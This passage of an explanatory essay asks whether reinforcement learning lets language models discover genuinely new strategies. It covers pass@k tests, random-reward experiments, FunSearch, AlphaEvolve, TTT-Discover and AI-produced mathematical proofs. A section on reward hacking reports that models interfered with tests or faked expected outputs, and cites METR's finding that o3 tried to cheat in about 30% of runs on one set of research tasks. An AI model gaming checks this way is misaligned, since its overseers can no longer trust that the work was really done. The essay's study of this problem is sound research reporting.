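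Studies of the models' internals have not settled whether RL adds abilities. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) found that distillation switched on many new attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, while RL made a few targeted changes to existing pathways. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RL changed what models wrote without reshaping how they represented arithmetic errors internally. In contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that appeared only during RL. But a new feature is not necessarily a new ability, and small changes inside a model can greatly affect a long solution.

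*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the base model already suits the task. The pretraining data of models such as Qwen contains a lot of competition mathematics, so RL can add little there except reliability. RL most clearly adds abilities on unfamiliar tasks that the model can solve by combining steps it can already do.

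### Move 37 under the same test

Oddly, whether pass@k classed move 37 as new would probably depend on k, the number of samples. With 10,000 samples, the AlphaGo network trained on human games would have about a 63% chance of playing the move at least once, so the test would probably class it as an existing ability. With 1,024 samples, the chance is only about 10%, so the move would probably count as new.

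Neither verdict accounts for AlphaGo's ability to recognise that the move was good, because pass@k assumes a checker that picks out the right answers. Formal mathematics has such a checker, but Go has no answer key for individual moves. If training raised a network's chance of playing move 37 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4, the network would have improved a great deal, but its pass@10,000 would rise only from 63% to nearly 100%.

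The measure is also of little use for solutions that the model has almost no chance of sampling. If a proof needs ten unusual ideas and the model independently produces each one 1 time in 100, the chance of all ten together is 1 in 10²⁰, which is too small for sampling at any practical k to find the proof. RL that made each idea ten times as likely would make the proof ten billion times as likely. Whether to call that sharpening or discovery is mostly a matter of definition.

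### Random rewards and the "aha moment"

Some gains from RL involve no new ability. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding right answers raised it by 29.1. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, or got worse.

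Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen's tendency to reason by writing code, even when it cannot run the code. Its answers were more accurate when it reasoned this way, and RL made it do so more often. Random rewards could produce this change because the training algorithm limits the size of each update in a way that happens to favour what the model already does often.

Training on a single problem can also improve a model's scores substantially. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a smaller Qwen model went from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 after practising on one problem, though only 8.6 points of the gain came from something other than learning the expected answer format. Llama also improved, but by less. One problem cannot teach a model most of school mathematics, so the model must already have had that knowledge.

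These experiments are a good reason to distrust gains shown only with Qwen models on familiar tests, especially since Wen and colleagues could not rule out that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 problems in pretraining. But the experiments do not explain the gains on the robot puzzles, where the model started at zero and reached a perfect score when trained with correct rewards.

The dispute over the "aha moment" is similar. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by RL without first showing it worked solutions. In the middle of an algebra problem, a version of the model stopped, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek presented this as a strategy the model had developed by itself. Other researchers soon found self-correction in base models, as Yuan and colleagues note in the blog version of their paper. Gandhi and colleagues (2025)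 found that checking and backtracking were common in a Qwen base model and rare in a Llama one. The Llama model improved much less under RL until they gave it examples of these behaviors.

In an example printed by Yue and colleagues, a Qwen base model is asked how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It arrives at a negative number, remarks that this is impossible and starts again. On its third approach it gets the right answer, 73. The paper presents the solution as correct, but the last calculation contains two slips of 100 that cancel out, since the model writes 1,924 − 805 where it should have 2,024 − 905. The example supports both sides, because it shows that the base model could already notice an error and retry, but also that people can miss wrong working behind a right answer even when they are looking for it. RL probably did not create self-correction in R1-Zero,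 but it made the model use it often enough to matter.

### Reward hacking

RL also finds strategies that its developers never wanted. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind argued that reward hacking and inventive solutions like move 37 come from the same ability to find unexpected ways to score well. Safety researchers infer that developers cannot use a reward's intended purpose to predict what a system will learn, and that this problem may grow as systems get better at searching.

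Early cases support the view that RL can discover new strategies. In 2016, an OpenAI system playing a boat-racing game learned to outscore human players by circling to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. In 2019, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited the simulated physics in ways their designers had not known were possible. These systems had no human text to copy, so RL must have found the strategies.

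Language models trained with RL have mostly cheated in familiar ways. In programming tasks, they have interfered with the tests or produced the expected output without doing the work. Programmers have written about such cheating for decades, so it is unlikely to be new to the models. These cases show that RL can make an unwanted behaviour common, but they are weaker evidence than the game-playing cases that RL can discover new strategies.

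Wen and colleagues' mathematics shows when this will happen. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning earns the reward, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and q the share of answers with sound reasoning. The average push that training gives to a sound answer is then

(1 − q)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the spread of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training favours sound reasoning even though it checks only the result. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw this in their grammar, where RL kept invalid shortcuts rare because they turned up more often in failures. But if a cheat succeeds more reliably than honest work, the sign reverses and the same training spreads the cheat.

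Rates of attempted cheating vary widely with the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had attempted to cheat in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks and in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. METR said one likely reason was that the model could see how the research tasks were scored.

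## Whether AI discoveries are new, and what produced them

A discovery made with AI is evidence that RL can discover new strategies only if the result had not been recorded before and RL helped produce it. Some of the best-known discoveries were new, but it is unclear whether RL helped produce them. For example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found new mathematics using language models whose weights did not change during the search.

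### Search with a frozen model

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, which looks for a program that scores well on a given problem. People write the scoring function and the outline of a program, leaving one part for FunSearch to fill in. At each step, FunSearch picks two of the better programs found so far, puts them into a prompt in order of score and asks a language model to write the next one in the series. FunSearch then runs the new program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score for use in later prompts. To preserve variety, it keeps separate populations of programs and periodically restarts the worst half of the populations from the best programs in the others.

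The model is frozen, so the search doesn't train it. A good program changes the next prompt, but not how likely the model is to give a particular answer to a given prompt. Deleting the stored programs would erase everything the search had found.

FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points with no three on a line. Each point has *n* coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. FunSearch wrote a short function that ranks the points, and human-written code then added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. For a related problem, the researchers read the winning program, noticed that it treated 12 coordinates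 as four groups of three, and used this symmetry to improve the result.

The 512-point set had not been recorded before, and nobody had used RL to train the model on the problem. The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues took about a million samples from it and found that the exact choice of model made little difference, which suggests that much of the success came from the search.

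*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a more capable successor to FunSearch. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines of code, where FunSearch managed 10 to 20, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Unlike FunSearch, it performs better with a stronger language model. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate fewer, better ones. Google had used some RL to train the Gemini models, which may have improved their proposals, but the search did not depend on further training.

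A search can reach a record score without finding a new idea. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run.

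People also contribute more than the loop suggests. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again within each of the seven block products, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

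Saving one multiplication matters because the same method works on larger matrices. A 1,024×1,024 matrix is a 4×4 arrangement nested five levels deep, so multiplying two of them takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10% fewer.

AlphaEvolve found the new scheme indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such schemes numerically. It started with a standard program and made 15 successive changes. Each version's score depended on how few multiplications its schemes needed.

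Older schemes need only 46 multiplications, which might seem to make 48 unremarkable. Rosowski (2020), in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm*, gives a formula for the number of multiplications when *n* is even, n(lm + l + m − 1)/2, which comes to 46 when all three dimensions are 4. But these schemes assume that the entries commute, meaning that xy = yx. For example, one step of Rosowski's method computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ as

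a₁(b₁ + a₂) + a₂(b₂ − a₁)

Multiplying this out leaves two extra terms, a₁a₂ − a₂a₁. They cancel if the entries are ordinary numbers, but not if the entries are blocks, because the order of multiplication matters for matrices. The 46-multiplication scheme therefore works on a single 4×4 matrix of numbers but not on larger matrices divided into blocks. Novikov and colleagues mention such schemes in a footnote and exclude them for this reason.

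A more serious challenge to AlphaEvolve's priority is that Igor Kaporin used a conventional numerical method to get a similar result, which he published in November 2024, six months before DeepMind's announcement. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) cites his paper, along with later work indicating that his scheme and AlphaEvolve's are not versions of each other. AlphaEvolve's scheme was therefore probably new, but it may not have been the first to need only 48 multiplications.

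AlphaEvolve's version also required complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Dumas and colleagues removed them with a change of coordinates, so the scheme uses only fractions and still needs 48 multiplications.

RL has also set a record on nearly the same problem. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which learned by RL and used no language model, found a scheme with 47 multiplications. The scheme works only in arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, the frozen language model with a search around it did better than AlphaTensor.

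Later work on very large matrices shows how hard it can be to divide the credit between the researchers and AlphaEvolve. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound, from 2.371339 to 2.371177, on the exponent that describes how the amount of computation grows with matrix size. About 60% of the gain came from the researchers' redesign of the calculation, before they applied AlphaEvolve.

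### Training on the problem itself

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of RL's contribution. Its method, TTT-Discover, keeps the loop of proposing, scoring and reusing solutions, but also trains the model during the search, starting from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 512 attempts at a single problem, and RL then updated its weights. A full run of 25,600 attempts cost about $500.

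Because a discovery needs only one excellent solution, Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced the usual average reward with

J = log E[ e^(βR) ]

where R is the reward and β controls how much the best attempts dominate. At β = 5, an attempt that scores one point more than another counts about 148 times as much. To decide which earlier solution to build on, they adapted AlphaGo's search formula, with Q as the best result so far instead of the average.

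TTT-Discover was also compared with 25,600 independent samples from its starting model, drawn with no further training and no reuse of earlier solutions. One test was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, posed in 1955. It asks how to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs as few times as possible. As n grows, that minimum count, divided by n, approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown. Researchers try to find the smallest upper bound they can on this constant. The best human bound was 0.380927 and AlphaEvolve's was 0.380924. Independent sampling reached 0.380906, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. Sampling alone therefore accounts for about 40% of TTT-Discover's improvement on the human record.

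The difference was much larger on a programming task that involved speeding up a calculation used to predict protein structures. On Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, the best program from independent sampling took 5,390 microseconds, while TTT-Discover's took 1,161. The best human program took 1,371.

RL does not deserve all the credit for that gap, because TTT-Discover also reused earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two parts separately, timing the programs on their own system:

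| Method | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 5,352 |
| RL without reuse | 5,274 |
| Reuse without RL | 2,061 |
| RL and reuse together | 1,203 |

RL alone barely helped. Reuse alone accounted for most of the gain but still left the model well behind the best human, and only the two together beat the human record. Each figure is the best result of a single run, so luck may have affected the exact numbers. Still, the pattern resembles AlphaGo, where learning and search worked better together than either did alone. Because OpenAI had already used RL to train gpt-oss-120b, the experiment measures the benefit of further RL on one problem, not of RL over a base model.

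The winning program was new, but its strategy was familiar. The organisers of the programming competition reviewed it and found it similar to the best human solutions and better executed. It combined more operations into single steps to reduce memory traffic, used less precise numbers and left the largest multiplications to an existing library. Here RL clearly helped produce a better result without a new concept.

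TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve on one mathematical inequality and did not beat the best human program in a second chip-programming contest. It also needs a score that rewards small improvements, which a proof checker does not provide because it only accepts or rejects a proof. AlphaProof partly avoids this difficulty by training on easier variants of the problem.

### Old solutions announced as new

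A proof that seems new may already exist in a paper that few people have read. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Hassabis called the announcement "embarrassing", and Weil deleted it. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the finds, acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature but argued that finding them was still valuable. This was a fair point because the papers were hard to find, but all ten solutions had already been published.

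The same mistake soon happened again. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and a friend had obtained from a language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In January 2026, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier proof. The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had gone through 700 problems listed as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine others.

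So an "open" label is weak evidence that a solution to an obscure problem is new. An earlier solution to a famous problem is much less likely to have been overlooked, because specialists have followed those problems for decades.

### The results of 2026

The first famous one to be resolved was the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

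Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so the result was surprising as well as new. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman, who announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, called it "a really impressive piece of work". Human mathematicians quickly learned from the result, as Go players did from AlphaGo. They substantially improved it within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

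On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. According to the group theorist Xiaolei Wu, the list included almost all the major open problems in his field. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is new beyond reasonable doubt, but a human expert helped find it.

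### How original the proofs are

The Unique Games proof may be the strongest case of an AI producing a new idea. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI had come up with a "completely new bizarre code", according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that checking a few places can reveal an error. Earlier attempts at a proof had relied on two standard codes and got stuck. In a three-hour talk that Aaronson (2026) shared in November, Moshkovitz explained how the AI's tree-based code gets around the limitations of those two codes.

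Other proofs reuse human ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick of his own, which replaces a geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as they could be. He still called the proofs "deeply creative", and remarked that mathematicians are often said to have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

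His example supports both sides of the debate about RL. The trick was already published, so a sceptic can say that the model recombined what it had learned from human text. But Sauer knew the trick better than anyone and was stunned by where it worked. If recombination can settle problems that specialists could not, it is much more powerful than sceptics usually suggest.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has acknowledged that the models have not created new branches of mathematics. Doing so would be novel in the most demanding sense, which requires a new concept or question. The Unique Games code may qualify as a new concept, depending on whether mathematicians find other uses for it. On new questions, Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be.

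The number theorist Maksym Radziwill has objected that the proofs do not explain why their results are true. A person cannot read a 17-million-line proof for insight. This is a fair criticism of the proofs as mathematics, but it does not show that they lack new ideas. Explanations can also come later. A 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared within five days, and nine mathematicians published a streamlined version of the unit distance argument alongside the original announcement.

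### What the laboratories have disclosed

RL very probably contributed to these proofs. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it had trained the model with large-scale RL and that accuracy rose with more RL training. When a later OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the company's researchers credited advances in general-purpose RL and in using more computation when the model answers. Anthropic also uses RL to train Claude.

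Neither company appears to have published how well a base model does on the same problems with the same tools and the same amount of search. Without that comparison, nobody outside the companies can tell how much RL contributed to the results and how much came from a larger model, better pretraining data or more attempts.

The number of attempts behind these discoveries is largely unknown. Henry Wilton, a mathematician who cares about more than a dozen of the problems on OpenAI's October list, complained that the company had not shared how it chose them or how often its models failed. That information would help show whether the models solve such problems reliably or only after a very large number of tries. Outsiders also need it to calculate pass@k, which researchers routinely use to test models on school mathematics, so they cannot yet apply that test to the most important discoveries.
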